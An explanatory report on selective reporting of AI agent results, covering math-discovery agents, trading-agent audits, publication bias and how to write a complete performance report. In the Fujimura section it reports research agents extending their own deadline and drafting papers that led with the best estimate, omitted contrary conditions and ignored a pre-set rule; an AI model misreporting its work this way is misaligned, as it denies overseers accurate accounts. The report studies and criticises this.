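Developers often cite peer-review acceptance as evidence that their systems do good research. According to Luo and colleagues, The AI Scientist v2 and Carl had papers accepted in 2025 at workshops of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and Zochi had one accepted that year at the main conference of ACL, which covers language technology.

Carl and Zochi needed human experts to check their work at three stages, so people share the credit for their acceptances. The AI Scientist v2 automates everything from the hypothesis to the written paper. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that developed it, submitted three papers to a workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance.

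One acceptance in three submissions is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from 6% to 79%. Even this wide range applies only to papers the company considered worth submitting. If a developer generates 50 papers and submits the best three, a reader can infer little about the other 47 from the acceptance rate. A reader therefore needs the number of papers generated as well as the numbers submitted and accepted.

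Reviewers also disagree a lot, so someone who keeps submitting mediocre papers is likely to get one accepted eventually. If each paper had a 20% chance, submitting ten would give an 89% chance of at least one acceptance. An agent can write ten papers cheaply, and Luo and colleagues worry that some researchers will flood conferences with AI-written papers under their own names.

Acceptance is also weak evidence that a system reported its experiments fairly. Reviewers usually see the paper and sometimes the code, but not the log of every experiment. An experienced reviewer may notice more than the language model in the audit did, but still can't count experiments the paper leaves out.

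### 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on all 700 that the site still listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened to every one of them:

| Stage | Problems | Share of 700 |
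|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answer passed the agent's own check | 212 | 30% |
| People could grade the answer as right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct and answered the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new, at least in part | 5 | 0.7% |
| Apparently new and complete | 2 | 0.3% |

Aletheia's own check let through 137 wrong answers. Another 50 answers were valid but did not solve the intended problem, mostly because the agent misread a definition or because the problem as written was flawed. A computer check would not have caught these, since it verifies a proof of whatever statement it is given. Outside experts realised that Erdős had misstated one non-trivial problem only after Aletheia had correctly solved it exactly as he published it.

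Eight of the 13 meaningful answers already existed. Aletheia had found five of them in the literature and independently rediscovered the other three. The team spent longer searching for earlier solutions than checking the mathematics, and the search cut the number of apparently new answers from nine to five. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the five would merit a research paper by itself, and that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

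They also criticise the usual evidence that AI speeds up science, because it consists of cases where AI worked and leaves out the time people spend on cases where it didn't. In this case, people had to read about 16 answers for each one that was correct and answered the intended question.

This record is unusually complete, but 13 out of 700 isn't the agent's success rate at proving theorems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, notes that the 13 include solutions found in the literature, and that nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. The agent may also have produced more than 63 correct answers, because people did not check the 488 problems where its own check found nothing promising.

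A company could have summarised the project as "AI resolves 13 open Erdős problems". Now imagine another laboratory (an invented one) that attempts 20 problems and solves 13. It could issue the same press release:

| | 13 of 700 | 13 of 20 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.9% | 65% |
| 95% interval | 1.1% to 3.2% | 43% to 82% |
| Cost per success, at an assumed $100 per attempt | $5,400 | $150 |

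Someone with a new problem would expect very different things from these two agents. But the second agent isn't necessarily better, because its developers may have picked 20 problems they expected it to solve. A fair comparison would give both agents the same problems.

Aletheia's results are also a poor guide to the abilities of current agents, which have since solved far harder problems. But a weaker agent's record can show more clearly than a list of successes how attempts become publicized results.

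### Tests that fix the list in advance

First Proof is a series of tests that use research problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they haven't yet published. In the first round, the organisers posted ten problems and let anyone try them for a week. OpenAI published its attempts at all ten, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. OpenAI said that at least five were probably right, and withdrew its confidence in another after experts found it wrong. Publishing every attempt made OpenAI's record complete, but an open challenge doesn't show how many other teams failed without reporting it.

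In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organisers turned the informal experiment into a benchmark and tested four systems on ten new problems. ProofCouncil, an agent that makes many calls to existing models, solved six. It gave no answer to one of the other four because of repeated connection failures. It makes sense to keep that problem in the total, since a customer would have had no answer either. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports a cost of about $350 per problem. A single query to GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12 and solved four of the nine problems in the comparison.

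For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a good solution, but no single system did so well. A headline saying "AI solves 70%" would report the best of four results on each problem, chosen after experts had graded them all.

In the third round, in October 2026, the organisers gave each of five systems one run of up to 24 hours without human help, so no developer could choose the best of several runs. Referees read the answers without knowing which system had written them. ProofCouncil got nine of the ten problems right, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. The ProofCouncil run cost $1,888 and the Astra run $36, or about $210 and $5 per correct answer. With only ten problems, the difference between nine and seven could easily be luck.

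Wrong answers could lose points in this round, while blank ones scored zero. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a point, a system should submit an answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege submitted nothing for five problems. Siege's developers could report three correct answers out of five submitted, or three out of ten problems. Users can judge from the first figure how far to trust a submitted answer, and from the second how often they will get a correct one.

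The same paper tests another system, Ansatz, on the third-round problems after the organisers had released the solutions. Ansatz worked offline, and a second language model compared its results with the published answers. This comparison can show whether Ansatz reached the right conclusion, but it doesn't check the proof, so the result isn't comparable with scores from expert referees on the same problems.

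Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) applies a similar idea to 68 significant Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, with a fixed budget for each attempt. Like Epoch's office tasks, the list leaves out problems that AI had already solved, so scores on it probably understate how well agents do on Erdős problems in general. In Epoch AI's broader collection of open problems, each model gets four runs per problem and up to a million tokens of output per run (*About FrontierMath*, 2026), so anyone reporting a score from those runs should state whether it is pass@1 or pass@4.

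Researchers also need to say whether they are counting attempts or problems. *Bolzano* (2026) reports 3,800 attempts by a system that extracts open questions from research papers and tries to answer them. If such a system solved 95 problems, its success rate per problem would be 2.5% if it tried 3,800 problems once each, but 10% if it tried 950 problems four times each.

### The hundreds of results from OpenAI

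In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems. Each had been open for at least a decade, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000*. Mathematicians soon wondered about failed attempts. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2%. Nobody has confirmed the rumour, and it should not count as evidence.

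OpenAI gave more detail when it released 722 papers on 372 open problems on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company was also publishing the number of problems its internal model had attempted (about 4,000), the average computing cost of a result, and summaries of the model's reasoning on ten results.

The results include some of the most important in recent mathematics. In one, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which determines how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had never excluded zeros from a strip of fixed width. A computer has checked the proof in Lean.

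The success rate depends on what counts as a success. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the shares of the 372 results from which the table's numbers follow:

| What counts | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Problems that OpenAI says it fully solved | 234 | 5.9% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

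Even the lowest figure is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement reported a rate of 45%. One list of problems can be much harder than another, so the drop doesn't mean the model got worse, and either rate would mean more with the full list and an explanation of how OpenAI chose it. *From Solvers to Research* adds that OpenAI selected and combined the model's outputs for the release, and so does not treat 372 out of 4,000 as a benchmark score.

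The failures also raise the cost of each published result. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. If the unsolved problems took as much computing as the solved ones, OpenAI spent about 32 hours per published result, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000. The unsolved problems may well have taken longer, which would raise the figure further.

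*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results also came from a single prompt to a single agent. That suggests little human help with the mathematics, although people still chose the problems and selected the outputs, and a prompt can contain a useful hint. Leech and colleagues say that OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the proofs, which limits how far outsiders can check the claim. The zeta result did not come from the standard procedure, so the three-hour average can't be used to estimate how long it took.

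OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because they shared a construction with a sign error. By 10 October, it had repaired 14 others. Readers can follow these changes because OpenAI keeps a public list of revisions. Without one, a company could quietly delete its mistakes, and its record would look free of errors to anyone who saw only the remaining papers.

A Lean proof can also cover only part of what its paper claims. *From Solvers to Research* notes that, for one group of results about the volumes of convex shapes, the computer-checked part includes selected geometric bounds but leaves out some related inequalities. Anyone who labels a result "verified in Lean" therefore needs to specify which statement the computer checked. The statement for the zeta function is only nine lines long, so a specialist can easily compare it with the paper's claim.

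### Problems chosen for show

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) is a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. It appeared three days after OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that using such problems as a benchmark damages mathematics.

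Part of the medallists' argument is that famous problems served as "landmarks and lighthouses" because solving one nearly always required new ideas, which other mathematicians could then study, simplify and teach. They say that companies now rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or properly credited earlier work. A solved problem is then a less reliable sign that people understand the subject better.

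Companies have a reason to concentrate their effort on problems that will make headlines, and to announce those results first. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens over 88 hours. One success on that scale shows what its system can do with enormous resources, but a mathematician with an ordinary problem and budget should not expect the same. Some of Aletheia's Erdős solutions, by contrast, were at the level of a graduate exercise. A simple count of open problems solved gives both kinds equal weight.

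An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI helped assemble went further than the declaration. It asked developers to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI followed the group's advice on how to publish but rejected this request, arguing that it needs to evaluate its internal models to develop better tools for scientists. It also says it is working to release the model responsibly and will fund workshops to help people understand the results.

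Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends the wider effort in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that ideas of understanding and proof have changed before, for example when mathematicians accepted computer-assisted proofs. He thinks many people may need to work together to interpret an AI system's proof, as they already do with the longest human proofs.

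Publishing every attempt would make these records more accurate, but it would not answer the medallists' objection, because a complete benchmark can still reward answers that nobody learns from. First Proof's third round partly addressed this by scoring the clarity of each proof separately from its correctness. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, but only four of its answers earned full marks for exposition.

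## Judge a body of published results

Averaging many published results reduces random error but does not remove publication bias, because all of them may have passed the same filter before publication.

Suppose 1,000 teams each test a different trading agent for a year, and every agent has a true Sharpe ratio of 1. The standard error is also about 1, so around 159 teams will measure a ratio above 2, which is statistically significant. If all of those teams and a tenth of the others publish, the 243 published results will average 1.9, almost twice the true figure. Finding ten times as many papers selected this way would only make a reader more confident in the same wrong estimate.

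### Estimating what is missing

A funnel plot shows each study as a point, with its result on one axis and its standard error on the other. Precise studies should cluster around the true value, while imprecise ones scatter widely on both sides, which gives the plot its funnel shape. If teams hold back disappointing results, the wide end of the funnel has a gap on one side, and the published average is higher among imprecise studies than among precise ones. The table shows this for the example agents, with the same publication rule applied to tests of different lengths.

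| Length of each test | Standard error | Average published Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2 | 2.5 |
| One year | 1 | 1.9 |
| Four years | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Nine years | 0.33 | 1.1 |

An analyst who saw only the published results could extrapolate the trend to a standard error of zero and get an estimate near the true ratio of 1. This works only if the agents in short tests are really as good as those in long tests.

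Zhang tried a similar check on trading-agent papers, predicting that papers with shorter tests would report higher Sharpe ratios. Only 13 papers stated a usable ratio in their abstract or conclusion. The rank correlation was −0.10 (p = 0.36). With so few papers, a correlation weaker than about −0.48 would not have been significant, so the result is hardly evidence either way.

A p-curve shows how the p-values below 0.05 are distributed. It uses only the significant results, so it can work even when every failure is missing. If there is no real effect, these p-values are spread evenly, and 20% of them are below 0.01. If there is a real effect and each study had an 80% chance of detecting it, about 74% are below 0.01.

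The method assumes that researchers who search for a good result stop soon after they get a p-value below 0.05. An agent may instead try 100 useless strategies and report the one with the smallest p-value. If the strategies are independent, about 64% of the significant results from such searches will be below 0.01, and the p-curve will look much like one produced by real skill.

Selection models estimate how likely each kind of result is to be published, then give more weight to the kinds that are underrepresented. In the example, only one in ten nonsignificant results was published, so counting each of the 84 published ones ten times brings the average back down to 1. A real analyst has to infer that rate, for instance from a sharp drop in the number of results just below the significance threshold. The estimate also depends on what the analyst assumes about how the true effects vary.

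### Why agent studies fit these methods badly

All three methods usually treat studies as independent, but tests of trading agents often cover the same months. In Nguyen and Pham's table of eight systems, FinMem's test period falls entirely within FinCon's, and both fall within the three years used to test HedgeAgents and QuantAgents. If the eight results had an average correlation of 0.5, they would carry only as much information as about 1.8 independent studies (8 / (1 + 7 × 0.5)).

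Test length can also be related to performance for reasons other than selective publication. A developer who tests an agent on a three-month rally will report a very high Sharpe ratio from a very imprecise test. TradingAgents' ratios would sit at the wide end of a funnel plot, far to one side, even if every agent study had been published. A lopsided plot therefore can't show whether studies are missing or developers chose favorable dates.

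P-curves and selection models are also hard to apply here, because agent developers often aim to beat a rival system or a buy-and-hold portfolio rather than to reach p < 0.05. There may be no sharp drop at the significance threshold for a selection model to detect. The table of eight systems gives returns, Sharpe ratios and largest losses, but no p-values from which to draw a p-curve.

Short tests make these problems worse. The median test in Zhang's audit lasted 12 months, and a quarter lasted six months or less. Barton and colleagues say the wider literature largely judges agents by leaderboard profits over just hours or days.

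A corrected average for trading agents would therefore look more precise than it is. Rerunning the published agents under common conditions, as FINSABER did for two of them, takes longer but doesn't require guessing about the missing studies.

### What happened to published stock predictors

Finance offers a better measurement because researchers can recompute an old result on later returns. A predictor here is a feature of a company, such as its size or recent share price, that seems to forecast how its shares will do. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors from 80 studies. For each one, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest.

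| Period | Average return per month | Change from original study |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 0.58% | |
| After the study's data ended, before publication | 0.43% | −26% |
| After publication | 0.25% | −58% |

The figures for the later periods come from a regression that allows for differences between predictors. The 26% decline is an upper limit on the effect of luck and selective reporting, because some traders may have read early drafts and used the predictors before publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 points to investors who learned of the predictors from the published papers. Returns fell most for the predictors that had looked best in the original studies, as one would expect if luck had helped them.

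Twelve of the 97 predictors had t-statistics below 1.5 when the researchers recomputed them for the original period. Leaving those out changes the declines only slightly, to 28% and 59%. But the declines were about 10% and 35% in McLean and Pontiff's 2013 draft, which covered 82 predictors, so the estimates are sensitive to the sample or the method.

For agents, 26% is probably too low. The original stock studies covered an average of 27 years, so luck affected their results far less than it would affect a one-year test. A popular agent's returns might also fall as customers copy its trades, much as the predictors' returns fell after publication.

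Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. They catalogued 316 factors (their term for predictors of returns and for broader sources of risk) from 313 papers, and argued that a new factor should have a t-statistic above 3 rather than the usual 2. The catalogue leaves out an unknown number of factors that researchers tried and abandoned. In an invented example, researchers test 700 factors and publish 100, of which 50 are false, while another 100 real factors remain unpublished because they failed the test.

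A t-statistic of 3 is stricter than common practice but much less strict than a full Bonferroni correction, which would require about 3.8 for 316 tests. To reach the proposed hurdle, an agent would need a Sharpe ratio of 3 in a one-year test or 6 in a three-month test. The lowest of TradingAgents' three ratios, 5.60, gives a t-statistic of about 2.8 and would fail.

Other researchers think the damage is much smaller. Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, built a selection model for 156 published predictors and found that correcting for publication bias lowered returns by only 12%. They argue that if every predictor were useless, most of those with a t-statistic above 2 would be only just above it, and only about 6% would also be above 3. The published results are more spread out than that, so they conclude that many of the predictors must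 have been real. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) also found that most factors replicate, including in data from other countries.

Chen and Zimmermann say that a t-statistic of 1.8 is enough for predictors that can survive journal review. Harvey and colleagues set a higher hurdle, meant for everything that researchers had tried. A strategy straight out of an agent's search has had no journal review, so the higher hurdle is more relevant, but even that is too low after a search of hundreds of strategies.

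The sceptics also argue that many of the returns come from very small companies. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2017), in *Replicating Anomalies*, retested 447 predictors in a way that limited the influence of these companies, and 286 (64%) were no longer statistically significant. McLean and Pontiff mostly gave every stock equal weight, so tiny companies counted as much as large ones. A predictor can replicate under equal weights and still be of little use to a large investor, whose purchases would push up a tiny company's share price.

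### Audits of trading-agent papers

Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 trading-agent studies and judged whether each paper gave enough information to rule out six threats, rather than estimating how inflated the results were. Of the resulting 108 judgments, 20 did not apply, mostly because two papers only proposed a framework and two others simulated a market.

| Threat | Papers judged | Fully documented | Partly | Not at all |
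|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of information and trades | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| What the model remembered | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Choice of assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Choice of settings, and repeated runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Different market conditions | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Only four papers pass on market conditions in the review's text, because it rates FinCon and TiMi as partial where the table rates them as full. None of the papers corrected for the number of trials, and only a few clearly tested an agent on real prices for at least a year.

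The zeros overstate the papers' shortcomings, because a paper passed only if every relevant experiment in it met the full requirement. MarketSenseAI deducts 0.05% per trade and uses company accounts only once they become available, but it gets only partial marks for costs and timing. A pass shows that a paper documented its method, but the method may still be unsound.

Xu and colleagues chose the 18 papers through exploratory reading, so their percentages don't describe the whole field. They refined the criteria as they went and did not rerun any of the agents.

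Larger audits help to show which findings are general. Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Agent Architecture*, coded 30 studies, and Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, coded 80. Trading costs are the easiest item to compare, and roughly half the studies report something about them. Yao and Zheng found at least some information about costs or turnover in 47% of studies, Xia and colleagues found explicit costs in 59%, and Zhang found that 49% of 75 papers deducted costs. In the 18-study review, 50% gave at least partial information.

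The four audits are not independent, because they cover many of the same papers. Nine of the 18 studies in Xu and colleagues' review are also among Yao and Zheng's 30. Both teams judged the cost reporting of seven of those nine, and they disagreed about two. For CryptoTrade, Yao and Zheng found no treatment of costs, while Xu and colleagues noted a proportional fee. Yao and Zheng's counts are also provisional, because according to Zhang, a later version of their paper omits the counts until the researchers have validated them.

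Results on the choice of assets vary far more. Xia and colleagues found that one of the first 19 papers they coded explained how it chose its assets or handled failed companies, compared with 47 of the 61 they added later. Practice may have improved, but their method also changed. They drew the first group from several databases and audited a sample of the coding, but drew the second from a single preprint site and coded it in one pass. The rise from 5% to 77% is therefore weak evidence that practice improved. Xu and colleagues used more specific criteria and found no backtest that reconstructed past index membership or dealt with companies that had left the market.

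In Zhang's audit, only five of 75 papers deducted costs, protected against the model's memory and reported a trial count. A lack of tools may be one reason so few did all three. Kong and colleagues surveyed researchers and practitioners, and 74% of those who finished the questionnaire said that ready-made evaluation tools were scarce or didn't exist. But only 50 of the 112 respondents finished it, and people frustrated by the tools may have been more willing to.

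None of these audits measures how much the missing information inflates returns. Reported returns may already be net of costs that the paper doesn't mention, and luck can still explain the profit of a fully documented agent.

### AI scientists that learn from a biased literature

Publication bias could also affect what research agents try next, since they read published papers to decide. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that the agents could make the bias worse. A search for papers on a hypothesis tends to return the ones that support it. The agent turns those papers into a confident summary, and an automated reviewer rewards the proposal built on it for sounding novel and well supported. If the resulting paper enters the literature, later agents may cite it as independent evidence.

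For example, suppose researchers test a false idea 200 times. At the 5% significance level, about ten tests will support it by chance. If journals publish all ten but only 19 of the 190 failures, an agent that reads every paper will find support in 34% of them, even though only 5% of the tests supported the idea. If the agent's search tool is also 1.4 times as likely to return a supportive paper as an unsupportive one, about 42% of the papers it finds will support the idea.

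Chauhan assumes multipliers of 1.4 for the search, 1.3 for the summary and 1.2 for the review, which give an overall amplification of 2.18. Applying that to the odds in the example would raise the apparent support to 53%, though most of the distortion would still have come from the journals.

There is strong evidence that scientific literatures are biased. Chauhan cites a project in which about 36% of 100 psychology studies replicated, although around 92% of published psychology papers report success. He calls this 56-point difference the null result gap. There is also good evidence that language models handle flawed papers badly. In one study he cites, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers and never mentioned the retractions or other concerns.

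But nobody has shown that a working AI scientist amplifies publication bias by a factor of two, or at all. Chauhan based the multipliers loosely on studies of other systems and calls them first-order estimates. When he assumes lower values, he gets 1.33 or 1.52. His definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the index could never show that a system had reduced the bias, even if its agents looked for failed replications or reran the original experiments.

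A direct test would give the same agent two libraries, one with only the published papers and the other with the failed studies as well, and compare what it proposes. Chauhan suggests similar experiments, and one of his examples would suit this test. Psychologists had many positive studies of ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it, before a large replication in 2016 found little support. An agent without access to the replication could reasonably recommend building on the idea.

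### When failures get the attention

Selection can also make agents look worse than they are. People are more likely to share a screenshot of an agent doing something ridiculous than one of an agent completing a routine task. Suppose an agent makes an absurd mistake once in 10,000 runs, and people run it a million times a day. It would make about 100 such mistakes a day, enough for a steady supply of viral posts even though it nearly always behaves sensibly.

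The decline that McLean and Pontiff measured supports Izydorczyk's view that people with a profitable agent will keep quiet about it. Public results may therefore leave out both the worst agents and the best. Nobody can tell from the published papers which of these missing groups is larger.

Negative results go out of date faster than positive ones, because a newer model can usually do what an older one could and may also succeed where the older one failed. CryptoTrade's experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and much stronger models have since replaced all three. Some of Chauhan's evidence is older still, such as a 2023 finding that only 7% of the references in medical text by an early ChatGPT were fully accurate. At the recent growth rate of METR's time horizons, a paper published a year after its experiments describes models with about a tenth of the current time horizon.

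Some old negative results remain relevant despite this. METR mostly measures software tasks, and progress on those may not carry over to beating a market full of other skilled traders. The much newer models in rta-bench-1 also showed no significant alpha. When several generations of models fail the same kind of test, the task is a more likely cause than the weakness of one model. Criticisms of method, such as a missing trial count, still apply after newer models replace the one tested.

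Sceptics can report results selectively too, and a paper that debunks a popular claim may get more attention than one that confirms it. Zhang guarded against this by committing to five predictions before he coded any papers. Three failed, including his prediction that fewer than 10% of papers would report how many strategies or configurations they had tried.

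## Write an honest performance report

The people who run a test know most of what readers later have to guess. A developer who wants others to trust her results should decide before testing how she will judge the agent, log everything that happens, and report all of it.

### Before the test

To pre-register the test, the developer writes and dates a plan before seeing any results. It should contain:

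1. The claim, in one sentence, and the result that would count against it.
2. The tasks or assets, how she chose them, and the date of the list she chose from.
3. The comparison, such as an older agent with the same tasks and budget.
4. One main measure.
5. The number of runs and the conditions for stopping early.
6. The exact model version and the full text of the prompts.
7. How she will count crashes, refusals and unreadable answers.
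8. How many prompts, models and settings she has already tried.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to drift toward an irrelevant number. Depending on the model, the prompt and other choices, the same experiment could show strong anchoring, none, or the opposite effect.

The main measure needs an exact definition. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of a medical trial under eight definitions of bleeding, in which the p-value ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. "Fixed the bug" is just as loose, since it could mean that the tests passed, that a reviewer accepted the patch, or that the bug was still gone a month later.

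The number of runs depends on how small an improvement she wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real one at the 5% level, each agent needs about 16 × (s/d)² measurements, where d is the improvement and s is the standard deviation of one measurement. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about nine runs per agent to detect an improvement of two percentage points and 36 to detect one point, which implies that s is about 1.5 points. Repeating the same tasks doesn't show how the agent would do on different ones, so a broad claim also needs more tasks.

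To prove the date, she can publish the plan, or at least its hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one character of the file gives a different code. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for evaluation reports, also includes the score the evaluator expects, which makes it harder to present a disappointing result as a success.

### During the test

Software should log each run's configuration, start and end times, outcome and cost, along with any restart, prompt change or human help. If it writes the first entry before the run starts, a crash still leaves an unfinished entry. A prompt change partway through creates a new configuration, so the report should give separate results for before and after the change.

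Gencay sent every strategy the agent proposed through one evaluation program, which also kept the log. The agent could not get a score without leaving an entry, so it was hard to omit a trial.

The log has to record what each step produced. In one of Barton and colleagues' tests, 14.9% of the agents' requests to their tools failed even though the software reported them as delivered.

An agent's own notes are not reliable enough for a performance report. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) tested a system whose agents choose a research question, carry out the study and write the paper. In three of the five runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. The paper takes all times from the records of a separate agent that managed the runs, rather than from the research agent's own notes.

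### After the test

The report should include every run she started, the spread of the results, all costs (including computing and staff time), any correction for the number of trials, and every departure from the plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, also recommends distinguishing between the tasks an agent attempted, the tasks it completed, and the successes that someone outside confirmed.

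Fujimura's report is a good model. The plan was to report every run that started, without excluding or repeating any. The paper also describes 13 earlier development runs. A table lists each run's working time, interruptions, restarts, human advice and API costs.

Fujimura also reports departing from the plan, which called for five new runs after a pilot. After seeing three results, Fujimura decided to count the pilot as the first run and cancel the fifth new one. All five counted runs produced a finished paper, which would put the true completion rate at 55% or more with 95% confidence. The four runs that followed the original plan support a lower bound of only 47%. Because Fujimura disclosed the change, readers can choose the stricter figure.

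The agents' first drafts were less candid. One abstract opened with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. Another presented an improvement from satellite data, although scrambled data had produced changes just as large. The agent had ignored the rule it wrote in advance for that situation. The plans led the agents to correct their papers only because a second AI model compared the drafts with the records and caught both problems.

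### A sample report

In this invented example, a developer tests a new coding agent on bugs that her customers report.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new agent fixes more bugs than our previous agent |
| Tasks | The first 20 bugs reported each week for 12 weeks, one run each |
| Success | The tests pass, and a reviewer who doesn't know which agent wrote the patch accepts it |
| Runs started | 240 |
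| Unfinished runs | 28 (19 crashed, staff stopped 9) |
| Agent reported success | 131 |
| Reviewer confirmed success | 96 |
| Main result | 40% (95% interval 34% to 46%) |
| Weekly results | 20% to 60% |
| Previous agent, same bugs | 84 successes (35%), 6 unfinished runs |
| Human help | 18 runs, 11 of them successful |
| Costs | $960 in model fees, 30 hours of staff time ($1,800) |
| Earlier trials | Eight prompts, tested on older bugs |
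| Correction for trials | None, because she fixed one configuration before the test |
| Departures from the plan | A two-day pause in week 7 after a server failure |

She could have taken several other headlines from the same log:

| Headline | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best week | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Agent's own reports | 131 of 240 | 55% |
| Finished runs only | 96 of 212 | 45% |
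| All runs | 96 of 240 | 40% |
| All runs, successes without human help | 85 of 240 | 35% |

The best week can't be the headline because luck alone could easily produce it. An agent that always has a 40% chance of fixing a bug has about a 50% chance of at least one week this good in 12 weeks. A customer who buys the agent because of that week should still expect it to fix about eight bugs in 20. If the developer advertises the agent as working without help, 35% is the right figure.

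Leaving out unfinished runs also changes the comparison with the previous agent. Over all 240 runs, the new agent leads by five points, and the p-value is about 0.26. Among finished runs only, it leads 45% to 36%, and the p-value drops to 0.04. The new agent appears significantly better only because it crashed more often and its crashes were left out of the calculation.

If she believes that some crashes were her server's fault, she can add a second figure and label it clearly. Even if all 28 unfinished runs had succeeded, the rate would have been 52%.

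The cost per success is $10 for each fixed bug if she counts only model fees, and about $29 if she includes staff time.

### Patients who leave a trial

Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who stop taking a drug. In an intention-to-treat analysis, they count all patients in their assigned groups, including those who didn't finish the treatment. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial plans, warns that excluding patients who didn't follow the treatment can cause bias, particularly if the groups differ in how many patients stray from it or why.

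The rule is easier to apply to agents than to patients. Researchers may never find out whether a patient who moved away recovered or died, but when an agent crashes, the user gets no result, so the run normally counts as a failure.

Some studies of agents still leave such runs out. *Agents of Discovery* (2025), a study of agents working on particle physics, submitted 16 runs of each configuration but reported results only for those that finished properly and gave usable answers. Its charts show each reported run as a dot, so a reader can at least count how many are missing.

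Registration made hidden medical trials easier to find. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in September 2004, a committee of leading medical journal editors announced that their journals would consider only trials registered before the first patient joined. The 30-item CONSORT checklist for trial reports includes the number of patients in each group at each stage, the reasons for any losses, changes to the plan, and why the trial stopped. An agent developer could adopt those items almost unchanged.

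But registration doesn't stop researchers from changing the main measure, which Prieto and colleagues estimate happens in about a third of trials. In a 2009 study they cite, 19 of the 23 changes that could be assessed favoured statistically significant results. Some changes have good reasons, so a difference from the plan isn't proof of bias. The registered plan lets readers see the change and ask about it.

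*Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, a review of 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement, found that 62% of the 13 trials registered in advance followed intention-to-treat, compared with 21% of unregistered trials. Careful researchers may be more likely to register, so registration may not have caused the difference. Even among the 13 trials registered in advance, only four reported the single main measure they had registered without changing it.

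### Accounts that close

Investment firms could make their records look better by dropping the accounts of clients who leave. CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019), a voluntary code, prevents this by requiring firms to report on composites, which are groups of accounts that a firm manages with the same strategy. Every fee-paying account in which the firm makes the investment decisions must belong to at least one composite.

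Several of the rules would work well for agents:

- Closed accounts stay in the composite's past results.
- A firm can't apply a new definition of a composite to earlier years, or move accounts between composites because it changed tactics.
- Reports show the return for each year beside a suitable benchmark. They cover at least five years, or the composite's whole life if it is younger, and build up to ten.
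- They also give the number of accounts and the spread of their returns, unless there are five or fewer.
- If a composite loses all its accounts, its record ends. The firm can restart it later but can't join the two records together.

Suppose an operator runs four trading accounts of $10,000 each, which return +20%, +5%, −10% and −35% in a year, and then closes the worst one. The composite's return for that year stays at −5%, while an average of the three surviving accounts would be +5%.

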